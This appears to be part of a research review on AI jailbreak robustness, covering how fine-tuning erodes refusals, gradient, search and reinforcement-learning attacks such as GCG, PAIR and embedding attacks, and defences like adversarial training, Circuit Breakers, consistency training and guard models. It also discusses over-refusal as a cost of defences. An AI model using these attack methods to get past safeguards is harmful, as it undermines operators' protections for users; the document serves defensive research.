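In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned models with both dynamic attacks and fixed prompts. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets: Alpaca, three specialist sets, and two sets of harmful questions with harmful answers. They ran three gradient attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ), which all need white-box access, with five attempts per attack. They also sent each model 400 plain requests and 280 fixed test cases from a jailbreak collection.

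| Training data | Examples | ASR, plain requests | ASR, fixed jailbreaks | GCG successes out of 80 | Average ASR, three gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 15.0% | 11 | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 17.5% | 15.4% | 13 | 20.4% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 17.0% | 14.6% | 12 | 20.0% |
| Legal | 500 | 17.5% | 15.4% | 15 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 17.8% | 15.0% | 15 | 21.7% |
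| Harmful set A | 4,948 | 57.0% | 61.8% | 28 | 42.5% |
| Harmful set B | 4,994 | 62.3% | 72.1% | 45 | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues report the results of the gradient attacks as percentages. Their list has 80 prompts (12 on drugs and chemicals, 21 on copyright, 16 on cybercrime, 17 on manipulation and 14 on other crime), so each prompt accounts for 1.25 percentage points and the percentages can be converted to counts.

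They conclude that legal and cybersecurity data made the model more vulnerable, but the numbers are too small to support that. GCG succeeded on 15 prompts against the customised model and 11 against the original. If customisation had no effect and the two results were independent samples, a gap of at least four prompts in either direction would appear about half the time. Because both models faced the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt is a fairer test. Even in the case most favourable to their conclusion, where four prompts began to work and none stopped working, a result this one-sided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

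Pooling the results of the three attacks doesn't help much. The total rises from 45 successes in 240 to 52. Chance alone would produce a difference this large more than 40% of the time even if all 240 results were independent, and they aren't, because each prompt appears three times.

Chance alone would rarely produce the increases seen after fine-tuning on harmful data. A rise as large as the one from 11 to 28 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, and one as large as the rise from 11 to 45 less than once in a million. With plain requests and fixed jailbreaks, too, harmless data changed the ASR by less than one point and harmful data by at least 40. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on earlier experiments, likewise reports that harmless datasets compromised safety less than harmful ones. People can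 also fine-tune a model deliberately to remove its safeguards, and the brief warns that no known mitigation is guaranteed to prevent this.

A difference small enough to be due to chance does not prove that customisation is safe. With only 80 prompts, the GCG figures for legal data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a rise of about 16 points in attack success. The training was also light enough to leave general test scores almost unchanged, so the results may not hold for heavier training.

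The gradient attacks were weak as well. GCG succeeded on 13.8% of its prompts against the original model, while plain requests succeeded on 17.0% of a larger set. On the model trained with harmful set A, the three attacks averaged 42.5% and plain requests 57.0%. The prompt sets differ, so these rates are not exactly comparable, but an attack that does no better than plain requests is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do.

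Pandey and colleagues also ran one stronger attack, which changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of choosing words. Nobody could type such a prompt into a chat window, but it tests the model under more pressure. The attack succeeded on 62.5% of prompts before any customisation. After 500 training steps, the success rates ranged from 57.5% to 70.0% for the harmless and specialist datasets, and were 68.8% and 70.0% for the harmful ones. When an attack already breaks the original model on most prompts, customisation has less room to raise the success rate.

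The study found that light, harmless customisation made little difference to the attacks it tested. It did not test genetic search or attacker models, which Nasr and colleagues found more reliable than gradient-based attacks, so it does not show how well a customised model would resist those methods.

### Why refusals weaken

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into two groups. Some concern the model, such as the idea that refusals depend on a small share of the weights and on the first few words of an answer. Others concern the data, such as how closely the task examples resemble the safety examples. Several of these causes could operate at once.

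#### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Fraser and colleagues' control experiment fits this idea, because a model trained on its own answers learns little that is new and so should forget little. But if forgetting were the whole explanation, other recently learned skills should degrade as much as refusals do.

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals much more than knowledge. They taught the models science questions and then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. In versions of the two models that had received extra safety training, the attack success rate rose from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

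They also looked at whether the tendency to refuse had disappeared inside the model. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and one can estimate after each layer which word it would produce next. The team calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

A positive margin means the model leans towards refusal. In the original model, the margin became positive near the last layers. In the customised model, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. The customised model still represented something like "refuse this", but a stronger tendency to answer overrode it.

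Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples were enough to return the ASR to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. This suggests that the model had kept its underlying ability to refuse. Giving the same ten examples to a base model that had never learned to refuse would be a useful control. If the base model learned just as quickly, the recovery would be weak evidence that the customised model had retained this ability.

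Another piece of evidence in the study is less convincing. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the customised model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and the team takes this as a sign that refusals fail in the last layer. However, the model calculates its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the fault began.

The study also measures how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful prompt xᵢ with refusal yᵢ, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of yᵢ with respect to the weights of one part of the model. The Fisher matrix averages these gradients:

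F = (1/N) × Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the last layer, this value grew 11.2-fold for refusals after customisation but only about 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues argue that this sensitivity explains why refusals break so easily. But the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the model assigns the answer a lower probability, so some of the increase may just reflect refusals having become less likely.

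#### Drift along refusal-related directions

A model's internal state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Harmful prompts that the model refuses tend to lie in a different part of this space from harmless ones, and the direction from one group to the other is called the "refusal direction". *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured the angle between the refusal direction before training and the one after each epoch, and found that the direction drifted. The paper proposes adding a penalty to the training loss to hold the direction in place.

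*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates three things that might happen. Harmful prompts might move away from the region that triggers refusal, the region itself might change shape, or the new task might push the model's states along the directions that refusal uses. To measure change in the region, the paper describes it by k directions before training (the columns of a matrix B₀) and k directions after t steps (the columns of Bₜ), and calculates

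drift = 1 − (1/k) × ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

The last term is the sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀBₜ. If B₀ and Bₜ each have perpendicular columns of length 1, the drift is 0 when their columns span the same space and 1 when the two spaces are perpendicular.

Drift of this kind can accompany weaker refusals without causing them. Overall movement in the model's internal states is not enough to weaken refusals. Pandey and colleagues measured how far these states moved between checkpoints 50 steps apart. Early in training, the harmful datasets caused far more movement than the others. By step 500, the internal states of the model trained on Alpaca were moving about 24 times as fast as those of either model trained on harmful data, yet Alpaca left the model's resistance to jailbreaks almost unchanged. If drift does weaken refusals, its direction must matter more than its size.

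A related theory is that some task examples change the weights in ways that directly oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Training every weight of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these examples produced a lower ASR than the 76.2% from 100 random examples, but it was still 52.7% with one method and 66.7% with the other.

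#### Similarity between safety data and task data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals more when the task examples resemble the original safety examples. In that case, the safety training would cover too narrow a range, and fine-tuning on similar text could overwrite it.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the team built its own chat models from the base version of Llama 2 7B. The team trained each model on the same general conversations but a different selection of safety examples. One selection closely resembled the later task, one had little resemblance to it, and one was random. The team measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of the model's internal states at the end of each example.

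With 5,000 safety examples, models customised on Alpaca gave harmful answers in 44.7% of cases after high-similarity safety training and 39.7% after low-similarity training. On SAMSum, a dataset for summarising chat messages, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. The direction of these gaps supports the theory, but at 5.0 and 3.3 points they are smaller than the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds on another model. The paper's headline gap of 10.33 points comes from a test that also mixed safety examples into the customisation data.

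The result for the random selection also conflicts with the theory. With 1,000 safety examples, random selection gave a worse result on Alpaca (56.3%) than high-similarity selection (48.3%). Most of the damage also occurred with low similarity, since the low-similarity model with 5,000 examples had given harmful answers in only 6.7% of cases before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. Similarity may explain part of the damage, but probably not most of it.

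#### Learned compliance

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on which behaviour the training changes. Training a model to answer harmless requests it had first refused can also make it answer harmful ones. Training on ordinary Alpaca data changed little. After that training, three safety-trained models had average harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help.

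This could explain why harmless datasets have such different effects. Training a model on everyday questions that it already answers would not weaken its refusals. The security data in ElZemity and colleagues' study are more likely to weaken them, and several commercial models refused even to reword those data. The 476 cybersecurity examples in Pandey and colleagues' study had little effect, perhaps because many were requests for defensive advice. Nobody has compared the two datasets directly, and they also differ greatly in size.

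Learned compliance does not explain every loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues' models lost their refusals after training on ordinary Alpaca examples, but the heaviest losses came from training that also damaged their general knowledge. This damaging training may weaken refusals through a different mechanism than training that rewards compliance.

### Limiting the damage, and what it costs

#### Gentler training

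The LoRA results above suggest that developers can avoid much of the damage by changing the model less, although Guo and colleagues also used a different learning rate and batch size for LoRA, which may explain some of the difference. They also tried ASAM, a method that favours weights that still work well after small changes, but it reduced Llama's ASR after 100 examples only from 75.4% to 63.3%. Both methods protected the model less with more data, and extra safety training beforehand did not reliably protect it against full fine-tuning.

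#### Mixing in safety examples

A developer can also include some refusals in the customisation data. Hsiung and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. SafeInstr adds ordinary safety examples, which made up 3% of the Alpaca mixture. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) ties its safety examples to a hidden trigger that the provider can use to activate safe behaviour. The table shows the share of harmful answers after customisation on Alpaca, then a score for general usefulness (higher is better).

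| Original safety training | Nothing added | SafeInstr | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,700 or so examples | 32.3%; 5.96 | 21.7%; 5.66 | 3.7%; 5.26 |
| 5,000 examples, low similarity | 39.7%; 6.78 | 17.3%; 6.68 | 5.7%; 6.68 |
| 5,000 examples, high similarity | 44.7%; 6.89 | 27.7%; 6.79 | 14.7%; 7.19 |

SafeInstr and BEA both reduced harmful answers in every row. SafeInstr lowered usefulness by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while BEA's effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3. These uneven changes may be partly noise. SafeInstr did even better on SAMSum. For the model with the full safety set, it cut harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7%, and the summarising score rose from 51.0% to 51.2%.

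The safety examples need to cover the kinds of task users will bring. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) found that models were generally more likely to comply with a harmful request when it was framed as translation or classification, and that existing safety datasets worked better for some tasks than others. A new dataset covering several kinds of task lowered attack success across a range of them without making the models less helpful overall.

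#### Repairing the model afterwards

Guo and colleagues trained models on 10 or 50 safety examples after customisation, so a developer could use this method to repair a customised model. For Llama models previously trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the repair raised MMLU scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The only large loss was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where a fully fine-tuned version's score fell by 10.6 points.

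These knowledge and reading tests don't measure the most obvious possible side effect, which is refusing harmless requests. A model that learned to refuse every request that sounds alarming would also reach an ASR of 0%, and its answers to exam questions might not change. Testing the repaired model on JailbreakBench's paired harmful and harmless requests would show whether it refuses only the harmful ones.

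#### Changing the task data

ElZemity and colleagues kept the technical content of their cybersecurity training examples but had another model add warnings, legal limits and defensive uses. Models trained on the new version failed 4–6% of the "prompt injection" probes, compared with 63–72% for the original version and 8–10% before any customisation. The failure rate on misinformation probes fell from 73–78% to 19–22%, but remained above the 15–18% measured before customisation.

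This method suits subjects where refusing outright would defeat the purpose of the model. The main effort is in rewriting the data, which in this case meant nearly 55,000 examples and required a model that would not refuse to process them. The team reports failure rates and running times for the new models but no scores on cybersecurity tasks, so the effect on the models' cybersecurity skill is unknown.

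None of these methods is a general solution. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that those built for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model and the safety training it had already received. Developers therefore can't assume that a published defence will work as well when they customise a different model.

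## Does fine-tuning a model to refuse protect it from attacks built against it?

Safety fine-tuning lowers the success rate of most attacks, including many dynamic ones. But several models that looked almost unbreakable under one method of searching for attacks gave harmful answers to nearly every request under another. A low attack success rate can therefore result from good training, a poor search or both.

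### Supervised and preference-based training under one attack

Developers can teach a model to refuse by supervised fine-tuning alone or add preference optimisation. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, compared how well models trained each way resist GCG, an attack that uses gradient search to find a string of tokens to append to a request. They began with 13 open-weight models. Six had gone through preference optimisation for safety (two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families), and the other seven, including Vicuna and Koala, had not.

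Each search looked for a single 20-token string that would work on all of 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, and it could run for up to 24 hours. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, judged the answers. The team checked 256 of its labels by hand and found fairly good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some models answer harmful requests without any attack, so the team measured

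gain = max(0, ASR with the string − ASR without it)

With 25 requests, each extra harmful answer adds 4 points.

#### Strings found on other models

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that its strings transfer widely, even to proprietary models. Meade and colleagues used GCG to find three strings for each of the three groups of source models that had worked best in that paper, all made up of Vicuna and Guanaco models. Only some of the strings worked on other models without preference training, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and the average gain was close to zero on all six preference-trained models. Two other search methods produced the same pattern. Searching on preference-trained models didn't help either, since strings found on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version and vice versa.

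The team repeated the 2023 paper's procedure and got similar success rates on most of the models that the paper had tested. The strings worked again on GPT-3.5, though seldom on GPT-4. But the paper had tested too narrow a range of models to support its claim of wide transfer.

#### Strings found on the target

The team also tested strings on the same model it had used to find them. On Llama 2 13B Chat, three such strings raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4.0 points. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have raised the rate by 12 points, or 3 requests out of 25.

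The supervised models were much easier to break, although three of them refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models. One of the three was trained to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. It gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B-β, which had preference training, but it did not acquire Llama 2 7B Chat's resistance to attack. After 100 steps of search, the gain was at least 40 points on the supervised models and zero on both Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β.

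Attack strings found on supervised models also worked on requests that weren't used to find them. On four such models, the gain was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. It was nearly as large on hate speech and controversial topics, and smaller but noticeable on a set of more varied questions.

The study's one controlled comparison does not support the idea that preference optimisation makes a model more robust. The team trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO, and GCG broke both at about the same speed and to a similar degree. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models resisted GCG much better than the supervised ones, but the study does not show which part of their training was responsible. The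 models also differed in their data, and several of the preference-trained ones had undergone extensive human testing for weaknesses.

### Other attacks on the same models

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attacks to each target. On the open-weight models they used a random search guided by output scores, which needs no gradients. It succeeded on all 50 of their AdvBench requests against Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B and 70B, and against Gemma 7B. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the top score of 10. The team inspected the answers and found many false positives only for Claude 2.1.

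*HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GCG succeeded against Llama 2 13B Chat in 30.2% of cases. This falls between the other two results for the model, which were a gain of 4 points in one study and an ASR of 100% in another.

Different requests and judges probably explain part of this spread. Meade and colleagues also had a harder search task, because one string had to work on every request. Their searches ran for about 1,730 steps on average, compared with 500 in the original GCG paper, but the extra steps did not make up for using a method that suited the target badly.

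In principle, robustness depends on the worst case:

worst-case ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₓ J(M(x), gᵢ)

As before, J is 1 if the model's answer M(x) fulfils harmful request gᵢ, but the maximum now covers every prompt x that anyone could write. A real search covers only a tiny fraction of those prompts, so, leaving aside judging errors, its ASR is a lower bound on the worst case. A measured ASR near zero is therefore compatible with a worst-case ASR anywhere up to 100%. If the measured ASR is 100%, the worst case for the requests tested is also 100%.

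Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that no single method worked on every model, since different models were vulnerable to different kinds of prompt. A benchmark with one standard attack may therefore rank a model highly just because that attack works better on other models.

Both studies tested models that are now old, so their attack success rates don't apply to current products. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, dynamic attacks succeeded far less often against three recent Anthropic models, but these attacks differed from those in the earlier studies and were less closely tailored to each model. The newest of the three was the least robust, so each new model may need to be tested from scratch.

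### Adversarial training

Most of the harmful requests in ordinary safety fine-tuning are plainly worded. Adversarial training adds attacks to them. In its simpler form, the developer collects jailbreak prompts once, pairs each with a refusal and trains on the pairs. If L(θ, x) is the loss on refusing prompt x with weights θ (low when a refusal is likely), and each of n harmful requests has m collected prompts, training minimises

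(1/nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ L(θ, xᵢⱼ)

The prompts xᵢⱼ stay the same while the weights change. The model may learn to refuse these prompts and similar ones, but an attacker can look for new prompts after training ends.

The second form generates attacks during training, and aims to minimise

(1/n) × Σᵢ max L(θ, x), taking the maximum over x in A(gᵢ)

where A(gᵢ) is the set of prompts that the chosen search can reach for request gᵢ. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so developers approximate it. *HarmBench* describes a method called R2D2, which its developers applied to Mistral 7B for 500 training steps:

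1. The program keeps a pool of 180 attack strings.
2. At each training step, it takes 8 strings from the pool and improves each with 5 steps of GCG against the model's current weights.
3. It updates the weights to make the model resist the improved strings.
4. Every 50 training steps, it refreshes 20% of the pool, so that the model doesn't keep training on variants of the same strings.

The whole run includes 8 × 5 × 500 = 20,000 GCG steps, or about 111 for each place in the pool, whereas a standard GCG attack takes 500 steps on one string. The model therefore trains against many partly optimized attacks instead of a few strong ones, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

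R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it trained on, which succeeded in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 also improved resistance to every other attack in the paper, but sometimes only slightly. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later found that the protection was uneven. GCG succeeded in 7.8% of cases against the R2D2 model, PAIR (which uses an attacker model) in 59.9%, and prompts transferred from a tree search in 68.7%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached 100% against the same model by combining random search with another style of prompt.

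Drawing on earlier work with image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails against a dynamic attacker. They say training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. R2D2 closely fits that last limitation. As evidence that training on fixed attacks fails, they cite Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. Its reported ASR was 2% on a static benchmark, but their genetic search raised it to 96%.

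Adversarial training can also make a model less useful. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the R2D2 model scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, while the ordinary Mistral chat model scored 7.60. The two models also had different instruction training, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. *HarmBench* reports that the R2D2 method largely preserved general performance.

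### Circuit Breakers

#### What the method changes

Zou and colleagues proposed Circuit Breakers as an alternative to training against particular attacks. They reasoned that however a harmful request is disguised, the model must pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer. Their method is meant to make those states unusable.

It uses LoRA and two sets of text. One set, xₛ, contains harmful answers, usually without the requests that led to them. The other, xᵣ, contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusals. Let h₀ be the internal state of the original model at a chosen layer and h the state of the model in training. The loss is

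cₛ × max(0, cos(h₀(xₛ), h(xₛ))) + cᵣ × ‖h₀(xᵣ) − h(xᵣ)‖

The first term falls to zero once the new state on harmful text is perpendicular to the old one. The second keeps the state on harmless text close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it until the two terms count equally at the end. If an attack then gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the model's states move away from those needed to continue, and it outputs a refusal or nonsense.

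#### Original results

Zou and colleagues reported these success rates on Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Test | Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Static | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Static | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Transferred tree-search prompts | Static | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | Dynamic | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | Dynamic | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack | Dynamic | 80.4% | 9.6% |

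The embedding attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it requires access to the weights. Across all ten tests in the paper, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. General ability hardly changed, but the model refused more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The share refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B. At the Llama rates, an operator with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 40,000 more.

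#### Stronger tests

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack with better settings in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Its success rate rose from 9.6% to 51.7% on the protected Llama model and from 15.7% to 57.2% on the protected Mistral model. When they also checked 20 answers per request instead of one, it reached 100% on both. Part of that last increase comes from having more chances to succeed. The result is also weaker evidence against the protection because the same attack reached 100% on every other model they tried. They call the attack an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models, whose users can only send text.

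That caveat doesn't apply to the later result from Nasr and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning attack produced ordinary text prompts and succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers.

Circuit Breakers trains mostly on harmful answers, so Nasr and colleagues describe it poorly when they place it among the defences that learned from existing attacks, and overfitting to known jailbreaks is not a convincing explanation for its failure. It seems more likely that harmful internal states are less uniform than Zou and colleagues hoped. Their own experiments hint at this, because models trained on separate categories of harm were each most robust on their own category and closely related ones. Prompts that lead to harmful content through unfamiliar states could then get past the defence. The team had also chosen its training settings using static test cases, which give no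 information about what a search for new attacks might find.

### Consistency training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. This gives attackers another target, because the early steps may identify a request as harmful and later ones can still justify answering it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested two ways of making these models respond to a disguised request as they would to the plain one.

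The first, BCT, works on the output. The original model answers the plain harmful request, usually with a refusal, and the developer trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer to the disguised version. The second, ACT, works on internal states. It minimises

Σ ‖h(disguised prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the last few tokens of the prompt, which are formatting marks that both versions share. The model's state just before it starts to reason should then be the same for both. ACT can therefore only pass on refusals that the original model already gives to plain requests.

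Shah and colleagues trained each of five models on about 100 pairs of prompts, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects. For the dynamic test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each target. The table gives results for the original model, then BCT, then ACT.

| Model | Static ASR (%) | Dynamic ASR (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2; 0.0; 4.5 | 94; 1; 1 | 83.1; 80.7; 75.2 |
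| Qwen3-8B | 62.6; 18.4; 0.0 | 100; 30; 0 | 80.3; 79.3; 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2; 51.0; 2.4 | 100; 36; 14 | 60.9; 58.8; 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5; 14.3; 11.2 | 88; 57; 33 | 69.6; 69.2; 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0; 0.0; 1.0 | 97; 15; 0 | 75.9; 73.5; 70.1 |

Static tests would have overstated robustness here too. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT blocked every fixed prompt, but 15% of dynamic attacks succeeded. ACT held up better, and on three models 1% or less of dynamic attacks succeeded, even though ACT trains on a fixed set of attacks, an approach Nasr and colleagues expect to fail.

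However, the dynamic attack was weaker than theirs. Each attacker model trained on only 15 of the 100 requests and then had to write prompts for the other 85 as well. In at least one case, the dynamic attack also did worse than the fixed prompts: BCT on Qwen3-1.7B had a dynamic ASR of 36% and a static ASR of 51.0%. A separate search for each request would be a harder test, and Shah and colleagues did not try attacks that use gradients.

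ACT did resist one manipulation, which replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured answering. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT models mostly answered. In ACT models, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning begins.

ACT lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by between 2.7 and 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for BCT. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, which is the more obvious risk, but a related experiment suggests that this risk is real. They calculated the average change that ACT makes to internal states and added it directly to those of the original Qwen3-8B. At moderate strength, the model refused 61.2% of jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts. At twice that strength, it refused all the jailbreaks but also 20.7% of the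 harmless prompts. They also say it is unclear whether the protection would survive further fine-tuning, so a company that customises such a model would have to test it again.

### Training a model to reason about safety

Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for thinking through whether a request is harmful. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, TARS, developed on a small 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A short round of supervised training first teaches the model to write out its reasoning. The model then samples several answers to each prompt. An answer to a harmful prompt earns a high reward if a moderation system finds it harmless, and an answer to a harmless prompt earns one if a reward model finds it helpful.

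The harmless prompts are essential. When trained only on harmful prompts, the model learned to earn full reward by refusing everything, and its reasoning deteriorated. The team therefore added ordinary requests and others that sound alarming but are harmless.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with supervised fine-tuning and a variant of DPO, using the same starting model, the same prompts and a similar amount of computing for all three. For the version with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, they report success rates separately for answers with intact and broken reasoning. Combining these gives the ASR under two dynamic attacks, GCG and PAIR. Under GCG, it was about 10% for TARS and 18% for supervised fine-tuning. Under PAIR, it was about 6% for TARS and 26% to 31% for supervised fine-tuning. They also used one static attack but report only averages that combine it with dynamic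 ones.

How often a model wrongly refuses requests depends on the training mixture. As the share of harmful prompts in the training data rose from 10% to 90%, TARS became safer but refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which resemble dangerous ones. At the same level of safety, it refused fewer of them than the supervised and DPO models did. It also balanced safety against wrongful refusals slightly better than a Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B, which is more than five times as large. For that comparison, the team retrained Circuit Breakers without XSTest, because the original training data had included the test questions.

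This comparison also bears on the question Meade and colleagues left open. DPO did not give the model the kind of advantage the Llama 2 models had, and a larger share of harmful prompts made little difference to either DPO or supervised training. Reinforcement learning did better, perhaps because the model learned from its own attempts instead of fixed examples. But the ranking depended on the attack. Reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer than supervised training with reasoning under PAIR, but less safe under GCG. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more computing power, or a better target for the search, could attack TARS more effectively.

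Training a model to reason about plain harmful requests may not be enough to protect it from attacks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that a small amount of this training substantially reduced the success rates of several attacks, including the one from Andriushchenko and colleagues, but they remained high. The model was also weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. More safety reasoning data made little difference, which suggests that the training needs to include disguised requests.

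Letting a model reason longer before it answers can also improve robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this helps most in models that already have some robustness, for example from adversarial training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made small open-weight models more robust when the attacker could not see the reasoning, but less robust when it was visible. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its reasoning, so this protection is most useful for hosted models that hide it.

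### Raising the attacker's cost

Training a model to refuse may be worthwhile even if it does not stop every attack. Meade and colleagues argue that their searches for attacks used more computing power than an average attacker has.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but their threshold is much higher. They do not consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. This is a fair objection to calling such a model secure, but it does not refute the defenders' point, because many people who want a harmful answer would not run a day of computation to get it.

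How much the extra effort deters attackers depends on how many harmful answers one search yields. In Meade and colleagues' study, a single string worked on many new requests to the supervised models, so an attacker would need to search only once and could share the result. Strings found on the preference-trained models rarely worked on any other model, so each target would need a new search. In Shah and colleagues' study, success on new requests varied even between models trained with the same method. Against BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker model succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had trained on but only 6% of the others. Against BCT on Qwen3-8B, the figures were 20% and 31%, so what the attacker had learned worked just as well on new requests.

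## How do vendor safety models decide what to block?

Safety training can fail against a determined attacker, so many operators also run a safety model as a filter. Most of these filters are language models that compare text with a list of harms. The other main types are small classifiers that look for the wording of an attack, reasoning models that apply a policy written by the operator, and filters that a cloud provider hosts. The design determines what counts as a problem, so two filters can disagree about the same prompt even when each follows its own rules correctly.

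### Language models with a list of harms

Llama Guard 4 is a typical example. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, its model card, and Meta's *Llama Guard 2*, the guide to an earlier version, describe the basic process:

1. The operator's software fills in a template with the conversation, the list of harm categories and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chat model's answer.
2. Llama Guard reads the template and writes "safe" or "unsafe".
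3. If it writes "unsafe", it adds the code of each category that applies, such as S9 for indiscriminate weapons.
4. The operator's software then passes or blocks the text.

Llama Guard's list has 14 categories of harm. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from the industry group MLCommons, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. None of them covers jailbreaks as such, so Llama Guard can catch a jailbreak prompt only by recognising the harmful request in it.

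To build Llama Guard 4, Meta started from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers each contain one shared subnetwork and sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the specialised ones, which left 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the remaining model to classify text and images. The training data combined the data used for two Llama Guard 3 models with new multilingual and multi-image examples. It had about three text-only examples for every example with images.

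Operators can use Llama Guard on prompts, answers or both. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering answers, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. A prompt filter acts before the chat model answers, so it can block risky questions that the model would have answered safely.

Other vendors use the same general design with different lists and labels:

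| Model | Base model | Parameters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Whether text breaks a policy on one of four harms |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | Granite 4.1 | 8 billion | Yes or no for a chosen criterion |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories |
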